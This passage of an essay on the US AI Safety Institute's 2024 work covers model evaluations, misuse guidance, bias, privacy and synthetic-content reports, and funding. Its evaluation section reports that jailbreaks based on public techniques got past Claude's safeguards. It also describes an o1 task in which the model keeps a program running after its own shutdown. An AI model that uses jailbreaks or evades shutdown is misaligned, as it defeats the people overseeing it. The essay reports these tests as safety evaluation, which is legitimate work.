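The British institute used 47 challenges, which experts graded by difficulty. It had developed 32 of them privately, partly to keep the answers out of models' training data. Claude solved 90% of the challenges suited to a technical person without security training, against 82% for the best comparison model. At "apprentice" level, meaning one to three years of professional experience, it solved 36% against 29%, a difference of one challenge out of 14. British staff then gave Claude hints on some of the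 tasks it had failed, to find out how much human help it needed. On one of the hardest tasks, it found two of the three weaknesses in the target but could not exploit the central one even with hints.

Software and AI development is a less obviously dangerous field, but the institutes argued that AI that speeds up AI research makes it harder for safety science to keep pace, and that a general model could help someone build a specialized harmful one. The American institute gave Claude nine machine learning problems and scored its solutions on a scale from 0% (no improvement on a simple starting point) to 100% (the best human result). Claude averaged 57% and the best comparison model averaged 48%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

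To test the safeguards, the institutes asked for help that Claude would normally refuse to give, then repeated the requests with jailbreaks based on publicly known techniques. For the American institute, another AI model graded the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers got the lowest grade. With each of the four jailbreaks, at least half got a 4 or 5. The grader was an unreleased version of the new Claude that would not refuse to read harmful material, so the institute evidently had access to more than the finished product. On 50 answers that staff had graded by hand, the grader gave the same grade 32 times and came within one point 47 times.

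The British institute reached the same conclusion with its own jailbreaks, and both institutes noted that other companies' models were vulnerable too. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release. NIST's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, does not describe what, if anything, Anthropic changed as a result. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test and mentions a separate assessment by METR, an independent evaluation group.

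The institutes gave no verdict on the release and warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that the model was "safe or appropriate for release", because they had tested a narrow set of fields, in limited time, with methods that were still changing. This was honest, and it suited an agency with no power to stop a release. The findings also suggest, though the institutes did not spell this out, that weak safeguards mattered less for this model because its abilities were close to those of its rivals, and that the same weaknesses would be more serious in a much more capable successor.

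### The interagency testing group

On 20 November 2024, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's fields, which include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, the security of critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. The institute chaired the taskforce, and the other initial members were the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Homeland Security (including its cybersecurity agency), Energy (including ten national laboratories) and Defense (including the National Security Agency).

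The members were to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, assess national security risks and carry out joint red-teaming exercises.

The group gave the institute regular access to weapons expertise that NIST lacked, which addressed a weakness of the Claude test. The other agencies had no testing agreements of their own under the August announcement, so the institute could combine their knowledge with its early access to models.

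The membership also directed the institute's testing toward severe harm. The initial list omits the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination in hiring, and the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues deceptive business practices. Those omissions are reasonable for a group with "national security" in its name, but the institute did not announce a similar standing group of agencies for individual rights at the same time.

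The taskforce outlasted the institute's name. By May 2026, under the institute's successor, it included more than ten agencies.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, one of a new kind of model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their results on 18 December. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers cyber skills, biology, and software and AI development. It leaves out safeguard tests, which had produced the most striking results for Claude, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives no reason. One likely explanation is that the institutes had an early version without all the protections OpenAI planned for the public one, so jailbreaking it would have taught them little about the finished product.

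This time, specialists from other agencies in the new taskforce helped. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's attempts at the cyber challenges and judged how realistic the challenges were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

o1 solved 45% of the 40 public cyber challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved everything that any other model had solved, plus three more challenges, all in cryptography. The institutes considered this the one exception to a general finding that o1 was about as capable as the models already available. On the British apprentice-level challenges it did worse than Claude. (The opening list in the technical report gives o1 46% on these, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.)

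In biology, o1 was comparable to the best existing models and below the human experts on everything except tables. To check its method, the institute rewrote 200 of the questions about DNA and protein sequences so that models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Most models then did worse, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated their scores. But the new format was marked too strictly, and o1 lost marks for answering 380 where the key had 379. The institute wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real risks.

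| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model (November) | o1 | Best comparison model (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber challenges, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber challenges, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
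| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The o1 results are probably too low. The early version often made mistakes when using tools and formatting its output. Staff built ways for it to recover, but they still expected that a better-adjusted version might score higher. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user with more money might have got further with either model.

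The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the subject of the November test and a comparison model in December, so its scores show how much the measurements varied. It scored 57% on the machine learning problems in the first test and about 49% in the second, while its score on the apprentice-level cyber challenges rose from 36% to 46%. The model had not changed, but the American institute had allowed more attempts and more steps in the machine learning test, and the British institute counted 13 apprentice-level challenges instead of 14. These shifts are as large as most of the gaps between different models in the table. The tests could therefore show that neither model was a dramatic advance, which was useful to know before a release, but they could not rank models that were close together, and the institutes had warned readers against using the scores that way.

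The scores are now out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Today's leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### What the tests left out

Neither test covered bias, privacy or false content. The institutes explained why each field they chose could be dangerous, but not why they chose those fields over others. The closest they came was a general warning that they had assessed only some of a model's capabilities and that judging its risks would take other evidence too.

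The omission is notable because the institute had named individual rights in its strategic vision as something to test for before release.

Developers' own bias testing does not seem to explain why the institutes skipped bias. OpenAI (2024) reports o1's results on a benchmark of stereotyped responses, but OpenAI also tested o1 for illicit advice and known jailbreaks, which resemble what the institutes had tested in Claude. If a company's own results were reason enough to skip bias, the institutes would have had the same reason to skip safeguards.

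A better explanation is that the institutes had little time with each model and used that time where the government could offer rare expertise, such as that of National Security Agency staff. The effects of bias also depend heavily on how customers use a model, which nobody can observe before release. But these reasons explain only part of the gap. A tester can send a chatbot many versions of the same job application, changing only the name, and compare the answers. That test needs no secret knowledge and would have been no harder than the tests the institutes ran.

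Coverage of severe harm was also incomplete. The published tests included nothing on nuclear or radiological weapons. The strategic vision had mentioned risks to human control of AI, but the closest the institutes came to testing for them was a British programming puzzle in the o1 test, in which the model had to make sure a program would keep working after the model was shut down. Such a puzzle measures whether a model can do this when asked, but not whether it would try to do it without being asked.

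The institute took part in one published exercise outside these fields. According to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024 on mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in fourteen languages. The language questions had some bearing on the wider agenda, since weak performance in some languages can be a kind of unfairness. But the purpose was to practise running the same test in three countries, not to produce new findings, so the institutes accepted that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal differences between leading models.

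### Guidance on misuse

The institute brought the two agendas closest together in its guidance for developers, NIST AI 800-1. It issued a draft in July 2024 and a revised one on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. Both drafts are voluntary and have seven objectives. In NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the revised draft, they are:

1. **Identify potential misuse risk.** Before training a model, the developer predicts its abilities from those of similar models and writes "threat profiles". Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and the harm that could follow.
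2. **Plan to manage it.** The developer matches safeguards to the expected abilities and sets aside the time and resources to build them.
3. **Protect the model from unauthorized access.** This covers theft by outsiders and by employees.
4. **Measure the risk.** Cheap automated tests come first, and more expensive ones follow if the results are worrying or unclear. Red teams attack the safeguards, with resources as close as possible to those of a real attacker.
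5. **Mitigate it before deployment.** The safeguards should be in proportion to the risk, and the developer should have evidence that they work before relying on them.
6. **Monitor and respond to misuse** once people are using the model.
7. **Disclose** how the organization manages the risk.

The institute took a similar approach in the Claude test, using an inexpensive public benchmark as a first check and then attacking the safeguards. It acknowledged that such work is uncertain. A harmful act usually requires a chain of steps, and a model may help with only a few of them. Testers may lack a real attacker's expertise, and imitating one too closely could be dangerous or unethical.

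Both drafts cover weapons and cyberattacks, as well as the abusive imagery that Kelly singled out in August. The institute called the imagery a current harm and weapons an emerging or potential harm, and asked developers to manage both through the same seven objectives.

The method fits weapons misuse and abusive imagery differently. Someone who gets information about a weapon from a model still has to make the weapon, and the physical obstacles may matter more than the model's help. But once a model produces an abusive image, much of the harm is done, and the remaining step is to share a file. For imagery, developers therefore have less reason to ask how much a model contributes and more reason to focus on stopping the output. The January draft has long appendices on applying the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse, but none on imagery. As with the strategic vision,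 the institute included the wider harm in its general scope but gave most of the detail to severe harms.

The July 2024 draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* expressly excluded "bias, discrimination, and hallucination" (a model's confident false statements) and referred developers to the AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile. The January draft no longer names these three risks. It states more generally that the guidance does not address every important risk, and it refers developers to the same two documents. The scope hardly changed in practice, although the new draft gives less direction to readers looking for guidance on bias.

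The institute made several larger changes in January:

- **More readers.** The July draft was mainly for the companies that first develop a model, and the January draft still concentrates on them. But it adds a section on eight other groups, including cloud providers, websites that host models, app stores, independent auditors, government agencies and the public. A hosting site, for example, can ban misuse in its terms of service and report evidence of it.
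- **Marginal risk.** The institute now stated in the scope that the guidance applies to the additional risk a model introduces. The July draft had already asked developers to compare a model with the other tools an attacker could use, but had not made this a limit on the whole document.
- **No separate step for setting a limit.** In July the institute had advised developers to decide in advance what level of misuse risk they would find unacceptable. In the same place in January it advised them to match safeguards to a model's abilities, considering costs, benefits and the organization's tolerance for risk. This is more flexible, and it makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a company has broken its own rule.
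- **A new mandate.** Unlike the executive order, Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, of 24 October 2024, named the institute, and it assigned it to write guidance for developers on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. The institute cited both documents in the new draft. Its clearest presidential instruction had thus come through a national security document.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations in the revision. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the draft's advice for the wider supply chain and its greater detail on timing. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the public could comment on the new draft until 15 March 2025.

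MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) supported the July draft but asked for further guidance on accidents and on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies how people might lose control of very capable AI. The institute did not extend the January draft to these topics, and stated that the draft did not cover accidental harm to public safety. Because the draft was limited to deliberate misuse, it left out a central worry on each side of the argument over the institute's scope, namely biased systems that everybody uses as intended and powerful systems that do damage no human wanted.

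## Work on bias, privacy and harmful content

The institute referred developers concerned about bias to the Generative AI Profile, which another part of NIST had written, in both of its misuse drafts. The NIST laboratories did most of the agency's work on bias and privacy. Among the wider harms, the institute had a large part only in work on synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered). Critics later blamed the institute for all of this work, but the documents usually make clear who was responsible.

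NIST published four documents on 26 July 2024. *NIST, Department of Commerce announce new guidance to help AI developers* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes three as final NIST guidance and the fourth, a draft on misuse risk, as the institute's. The three were a set of secure software practices for AI, a plan for promoting AI standards abroad, and the Profile. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* described the misuse draft as the first guidance from the institute that the department had made public. But three months earlier, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order* had announced drafts of the Profile and of a report on synthetic content, so the department evidently did not count either as the institute's work at that stage.

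### The Generative AI Profile

The Generative AI Profile (2024) applies NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. Both documents have the main title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The Profile's listed contact is the NIST AI Innovation Lab, in the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST thanks eight of its staff and guest researchers by name, along with a public working group on generative AI. The institute appears in a general paragraph about AI at NIST and is not listed among the contributors, but Senator Ted Cruz later used the Profile in his criticism of the institute.

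In it, NIST describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. **Weapons information:** easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Confabulation:** false statements that a system presents with confidence, also known as hallucinations.
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** threats, incitement, stereotyping, and encouragement of self-harm or crime.
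4. **Data privacy:** leaks and unauthorized use of personal information.
5. **Environmental impacts:** damage from the heavy use of computing power.
6. **Harmful bias or homogenization:** discrimination, uneven performance between groups, and outputs that are too uniform.
7. **Human-AI configuration:** people trusting a system too much or too little, treating it as human, or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
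8. **Information integrity:** false or misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns.
9. **Information security:** easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves.
10. **Intellectual property:** unauthorized copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets.
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** this includes synthetic child sexual abuse material and sexual images of adults who did not consent.
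12. **Value chain and component integration:** data, models or software from other suppliers that nobody has checked properly.

NIST lists the risks alphabetically (its name for the weapons risk starts with "CBRN"), so their order does not indicate importance. Only the weapons risk and the cyberattack part of information security clearly belong to the agenda on catastrophic risk. NIST also limited the Profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This excludes most concerns about people losing control of AI.

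NIST did not sound alarmed even about weapons, citing research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers. That finding covered only the models tested by then, and NIST recommended continued monitoring. It also advised developers to write a plan for testing dangerous capabilities before they build highly capable models, and to involve national security professionals where needed. NIST links each risk to some of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it linked the weapons risk to "safe" and to "explainable and interpretable". The second link is more surprising, because a model that explained its reasoning well would be no less useful to someone building a weapon.

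### Harmful bias, from definition to action

Each risk in the Profile has a definition, a longer description and a set of suggested actions. NIST's examples of harmful bias include image generators that underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. Some also struggled to avoid stereotypes when users specifically asked for something else. Language models may work less well in some languages and dialects, and people who trust them to work equally well everywhere could end up worse off than if they had used no AI.

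Uniform output is a related problem because many products rely on the same few models. If several employers screen applicants with the same model, a single quirk could shut a person out of all those jobs.

People can disagree about whether a gap between two groups is a harm, because they can disagree about the right baseline. NIST dealt with this by choosing examples in which somebody is worse off than they would have been without an AI system. That makes the examples convincing, but it leaves out a common hard case, in which hiring software treats women worse than men but better than the human recruiters it replaced did.

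The suggested actions use the framework's four functions. Under "govern", NIST advises organizations to ask the communities concerned which uses are unacceptable, and to commission independent evaluations in proportion to the risk. Most of the technical advice on bias comes under "measure", where one group of actions deals with fairness:

- Run benchmarks that suit the intended use, such as pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Record their limitations, including whether the model could have seen the questions in training.
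- Compare performance across groups, using field tests, fairness metrics and red-teaming. Some red-team prompts change one detail about a person, and others give almost no context ("leader", "bad guys") to reveal the model's assumptions.
- Talk to communities to find out who could be affected.
- Look for sources of bias in the data, such as missing groups, or features like dialect that can stand in for membership of a group.
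- Check how much of the training data came from AI, because a model that learns from too much of it can lose variety.

Under "manage", an organization that finds bias can resample its data, reorder the system's outputs or train the model on deliberately difficult examples.

The prompts that change one detail about a person are essentially the name-swapping test that the American and British institutes left out when they evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that autumn. Other NIST staff had recommended the test to companies in July.

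For systems that sort people into categories, NIST names several standard fairness metrics. Suppose software selects some job applicants and rejects others, and that some people in both group A and group B are qualified. Three of the metrics then have these definitions:

- Demographic parity: P(selected | A) = P(selected | B).
- Equal opportunity: P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B).
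- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B).

Fairness metrics can conflict. Suppose 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 female applicants are qualified, perhaps because fewer women could get the relevant training. Software that made no mistakes would select 400 men and 200 women. It would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds but fail demographic parity, with selection rates of 40% and 20%. To achieve parity with the same 600 places, the employer would have to select 300 of each, rejecting at least 100 qualified men and accepting at least 100 unqualified women. Even if it made only those errors, the result would fail both of the other metrics.

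NIST advises organizations to apply such metrics "where appropriate" and, as in the framework, lets each organization choose among them. So a company could follow the advice and publish only the metric on which its product does well.

### Privacy

NIST's Profile describes how a model can reproduce personal data from its training material, or infer something sensitive about a person by combining scattered facts. Even a wrong inference can harm that person if somebody acts on it. The Profile's suggested tests include red-teaming a model to see whether it will output examples from its training data or reveal somebody's location.

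NIST's more mathematical work on privacy came earlier, on 11 December 2023, when it published draft guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a task from Biden's order. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the guidelines and links to them in the agency's computer security series. When the draft came out, the institute was less than six weeks old and had no director, so it is very unlikely to have led the work.

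An analysis M of many people's data provides differential privacy at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

If ε is 0.1, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so the result reveals very little about whether that person is in the data. If ε is 5, the record could make a result up to 148 times as likely, so the guarantee is weak. Software with either value would technically have differential privacy, and Biden wanted the guidelines to help government agencies interpret that label when they buy software.

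### The report on synthetic content

Responsibility for NIST's report on synthetic content was more mixed. The report began as a task under the executive order, and NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* describes the public working group on generative AI as supporting it. In the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024), NIST thanks ten staff and guest researchers, three of whom (Jesse Dunietz, Kamie Roberts and Elham Tabassi) had also contributed to the Profile.

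But the institute claimed the report as its own on 20 November 2024, when NIST's fact sheet (2024) for the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes described the institute as releasing "its first synthetic content guidance report". Critics who attributed this report to the institute therefore had official support for doing so, which they did not have for the Profile.

One way to deal with synthetic content is to attach provenance data, which records where a piece of content came from and how people have changed it since. The record can be metadata, information that accompanies the file. A cryptographic signature on the metadata lets the recipient check that nobody has altered it. Provenance data can also describe content that AI did not make, for example by recording that a photograph came from a particular camera.

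A watermark records the origin of content in the content itself. It can be visible, like the marks on photo agencies' preview images, or hidden in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words. One method for text makes the model slightly favor words from a secret list, which changes depending on the previous word. If the list always contains half the vocabulary, a 200-word passage written without the watermark will contain about 100 listed words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, so it almost certainly came from the model.

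NIST suggests combining hidden watermarks with signed metadata. A watermark can survive when people repost an image on other platforms, and metadata can hold more detail for those who receive the file intact.

Some detectors of AI-generated content look for watermarks or metadata, while others look for statistical regularities in text or odd features in images. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* reports that the second kind has been criticized as inaccurate and that its results are usually probabilities, which are hard to interpret. Initial research also suggests that these detectors are more likely to flag English essays by second-language learners as AI-generated. A school that used one to catch cheating could therefore treat those students unfairly.

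NIST acknowledged that nobody had fully examined how well many of these techniques work, that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices, and that none is a complete solution. Labels can also create false confidence. A genuine photograph with perfect provenance data can still mislead people if somebody presents it as showing a different event.

According to the research agenda, watermarks also have technical weaknesses. Text watermarks do not survive translation into another language, because a translator replaces all the words. Attackers can defeat even the strongest watermarks, although watermarks may still work against less sophisticated people. A watermark that is hard to remove may also harm privacy by letting others track content and any personal information in it. The absence of a watermark proves little, because someone who wants to deceive people can use a model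 that does not add one.

**Safeguards against sexual abuse imagery.** Labelling does little for the victims of abusive images. Somebody who finds a fake nude photograph of herself online is not much better off if it has a label saying that AI made it. For child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who did not consent, NIST therefore covers techniques that developers and platforms can use at several stages:

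- Filter abusive images out of the training data.
- Filter users' requests before they reach the model.
- Check the images the model produces before the user sees them.
- Turn confirmed abusive images into "hashes", digital fingerprints that allow platforms to recognize copies.
- Use provenance data to trace where images came from.
- Test the system, including by red-teaming.

Preventing models from producing child sexual abuse material takes safeguards at more than one stage. As NIST mentions in the Profile, researchers have found hundreds of known abuse images in common training datasets, so filtering the data matters, but a sufficiently capable model can produce such images even if its training data contained none. Further training can also break a model's safeguards, sometimes even when the changes look harmless. Testing is also difficult because possessing this material is a crime, so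 a red team cannot simply try to produce it.

### Research money from the international network

In October 2024, the institute called synthetic content "a priority" in NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* and asked funders, universities, companies and civil society groups to support research on it. It asked for technical work on watermarks and safeguards, and for social science, such as studies of how fake content affects trust and of the effects of using generative AI in teaching, counselling and caregiving.

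The subject was one of three on the agenda when the international network first met, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, alongside testing foundation models and assessing the risks of advanced AI. Governments and foundations announced "more than $11 million" for research, which the NIST fact sheet breaks down as follows:

| Source | Commitment (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | $3.8 million for the fiscal year |
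| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

Counting only one year of funding from South Korea and Australia, these contributions come to $11.27 million, which must be how the organizers reached their total. None of it came from the institute's own budget. The American contribution was also broader than the headline suggested, because USAID's money was for AI research, training and deployment in its partner countries, "including supporting research on synthetic content risk mitigation". Without USAID's money, the total is about $7.5 million.

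The research agenda of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes covers how to evaluate and improve the safeguards inside models, how to test watermarks and similar techniques, how synthetic content is spreading and affecting public trust, and what new methods might help. The version that followed the San Francisco meeting lists the network members that support it. The United States is the only one of the ten original members missing, although the US institute was the network's first chair. The network gives no reason, but the change of administration in January 2025 may well explain this.

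### ARIA: testing AI in ordinary use

On 28 May 2024, a week after the institute published its strategic vision, NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program led by Reva Schwartz of the Information Technology Laboratory, another contributor to the Profile. In an FAQ, NIST (2024) described ARIA as an "internal NIST effort" that would inform the institute's work. Raimondo made the distinction between ARIA and the institute's own work less clear when she said in the announcement that "NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute" were "pulling every lever" on AI risk.

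ARIA, a NIST program on the everyday effects of AI, partly fulfilled the executive order's instruction to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, though that instruction was mainly about severe risk.

NIST planned to evaluate each system in three ways, described in its *AI Evaluations* (2024). In model testing, evaluators compare a system's outputs with known correct answers. In red-teaming, experts or members of the public try to make it fail. In field testing, up to several thousand people use the system in realistic settings over several sessions, some of them under control conditions, and researchers study what the participants see and what they do next.

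Suppose a company wants to know whether a chatbot gives patients safe advice about medicines. Model testing might show that 2% of its answers to a fixed set of questions are wrong, and red-teaming might show that misleading questions raise the error rate to 20%. Neither figure measures how many patients would be hurt. A field test could show that most people check the packet anyway, or that the people most likely to believe a wrong answer also ask the most confusing questions.

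The institute designed its capability tests to find the most a model could do, so it gave Claude ten attempts at each cyber challenge. A patient usually asks a model once and acts on the answer, so the typical result matters more than the best one. ARIA was meant to measure typical results and who gets the bad ones, since a system with a good average can still work badly for older people or in Spanish.

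ARIA's field tests are more like randomized uplift trials than benchmarks, since field tests and uplift trials both compare what people do with and without a system, and both need many volunteers. An agency that learned to run one of them well would probably get better at the other. This is a more specific reason to combine the two agendas than the general claim that testing skills carry over.

ARIA also dealt with companies differently. NIST would test only systems that their owners submitted, and it would publish the results, but participants could remain anonymous. NIST has run evaluations of this kind for decades, and the arrangement encourages companies to take part and learn from the results. However, a company that suspects its product is biased has little reason to submit it. The institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were also voluntary, but they gave it access to whole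 series of major models from named companies.

The first round, ARIA 0.1, was a pilot that covered only large language models. NIST hoped to cover other technologies later, such as image generators and recommendation systems. By December 2024 it had published a design for combining the results of the three kinds of testing into a score on a "Contextual Robustness Index", according to Fenwick's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* (2024). Such a score makes systems easier to compare, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give a privacy leak relative to a wrong answer.

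### The consortium

NIST began looking for members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 2 November 2023, the day after Harris announced the institute. Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024, and NIST announced that it would be "housed under" the institute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a consortium member (FAS, 2024), more than 200 organizations joined at the start, including technology companies, AI laboratories, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. Membership later rose to more than 280.

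The consortium had a broad remit. The University of Southern California, another member, said on its website that the consortium's purpose was to develop measurements that promote "trustworthy" AI and its responsible use, and that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products through it. According to Nextgov's *Commerce announces AI safety consortium* (2024), its first tasks were guidance on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and watermarking synthetic content.

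White, Malaika and colleagues, writing for a Linux Foundation group that took part, list five original working groups. They fall roughly into these categories:

| Working group | Closest agenda |
|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Wider harms: the subject of the Profile, though that includes weapons |
| Synthetic data | Wider harms, if this is the group that dealt with watermarking |
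| Capability evaluations | Severe risk |
| Red-teaming | Both: testers can look for prejudice or for help with weapons |
| Safety and security | Mostly severe risk |

One of the task forces Kelly described in July 2024 was to get organizations to adopt the framework and the Profile. So the institute helped promote the Profile through its consortium, though it had not written the document.

It is much harder to find out what the groups achieved. When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST did publish a short notice of the first full meeting, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, which reports that members discussed progress in 2024 and priorities for 2025. The December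 2024 meeting was open only to members, according to Werner (2024) in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

Companies may discuss the weaknesses of their products more openly in private meetings, but outsiders cannot tell which met more often, the group on capability evaluations or the one on synthetic data. The consortium's membership shows whom the institute consulted but is poor evidence of its priorities.

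### Who produced what in 2024

NIST also did work in 2024 outside the Profile and the institute's tests. Its page about the executive order lists a February agreement with a nonprofit research consortium to develop safety tools for synthetic biology. In July, NIST released Dioptra, free software that the agency says helps people measure how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

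| Agenda | Output in 2024 | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Agreement on safety tools for synthetic biology (February) | NIST |
| Severe risk | Draft guidance on misuse, which also covers abusive imagery (July) | The institute |
| Severe risk | Test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November) | The institute and its British counterpart |
| Severe risk | Taskforce on national security testing (November) | The institute, with other agencies |
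| Severe risk | Test of o1 (December) | The institute and its British counterpart |
| Wider harms | ARIA launch (May) and evaluation design (December) | Information Technology Laboratory |
| Wider harms | Generative AI Profile, which also covers weapons and cyberattacks (July) | Information Technology Laboratory |
| Wider harms | Call for research on synthetic content (October) | The institute |
| Wider harms | Report on synthetic content, NIST AI 100-4 (November) | NIST staff and guest researchers; the institute released it |
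| Wider harms | Research agenda and funding on synthetic content (November) | The international network, with the institute as chair |
| Both | Launch of the consortium (February) | The institute |
| Both | Secure software practices for AI (July) | NIST |
| Both | Plan for AI standards abroad (July) | NIST |
| Both | Dioptra software (July) | NIST |
| Both | Joint test of Llama 3.1 (November) | The institute, with Britain and Singapore |

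The table has five entries for each agenda, so NIST as a whole appears evenly balanced. The institute contributed to four of the five entries on severe risk and three of the five on wider harms, all three of which concern synthetic content. Other parts of NIST were responsible for the work on bias and the December 2023 privacy guidelines. Critics were right that the institute was concerned with more than catastrophe, but the Profile and ARIA were poor evidence of this.

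The count weights every output equally, although they took very different amounts of work. The October call for research is about a page long, while each test of an unreleased model took far more preparation and ended in a long technical report. Measured by staff time, the institute's work may have focused more on severe risk than the table indicates.

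## Staff, money and the dispute over scope

The institute needed money to pursue either agenda, and at first it had none. President Biden gave NIST new tasks by executive order, but only Congress can appropriate funds. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of machine learning ethics at Twitter, called the institute an "unfunded mandate" in VentureBeat's February 2024 report *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*.

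### Up to $10 million

In the *USAISI Funding Letter* (2024) from the Office of Senator Todd Young, four senators, two from each party, asked the Senate's appropriators for $10 million. They understood that NIST would use it to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, speed up its work on testing environments, set up a joint research center and support the consortium. Six members of the House made the same request in February, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from the Office of Representative Haley Stevens. Neither group listed bias or privacy among the uses.

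Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in March 2024. Chuck Schumer called the money a down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. His office expected it to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, roughly the two areas the institute later worked on.

The money came while the rest of the agency was shrinking. Congress had cut NIST's total budget from $1,627.3 million to $1,460 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion*, so even the full $10 million was less than 1% of the agency's budget. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House Science Committee in May that she had frozen hiring and cut back some programs, as Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's AI work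 but worried that the new duties would take "focus away from core NIST programs". According to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024), NIST had let go of students and postdocs working on electric vehicle, clinical and biological standards. Scientists elsewhere in the agency therefore had some reason to resent a new office, regardless of its agenda.

Britain was spending much more. Gregory Allen of CSIS put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million, and said it already had dozens of technical staff. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, adds the European Union, Canada and Singapore to the comparison. It found that the United States had announced the least money in total and that its annual funding was "middling at best".

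NIST (2024) had asked for far more for fiscal year 2025, requesting $82.7 million and 72 positions for AI, up from $35 million and 28 positions. These figures include NIST's other AI work, so the institute presumably had fewer than 28 positions. The 44 new posts would have included 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. The social scientists' salaries would have come to about $1.3 million a year. About $27 million of the $47.7 million increase was for outside research through contracts and grants.

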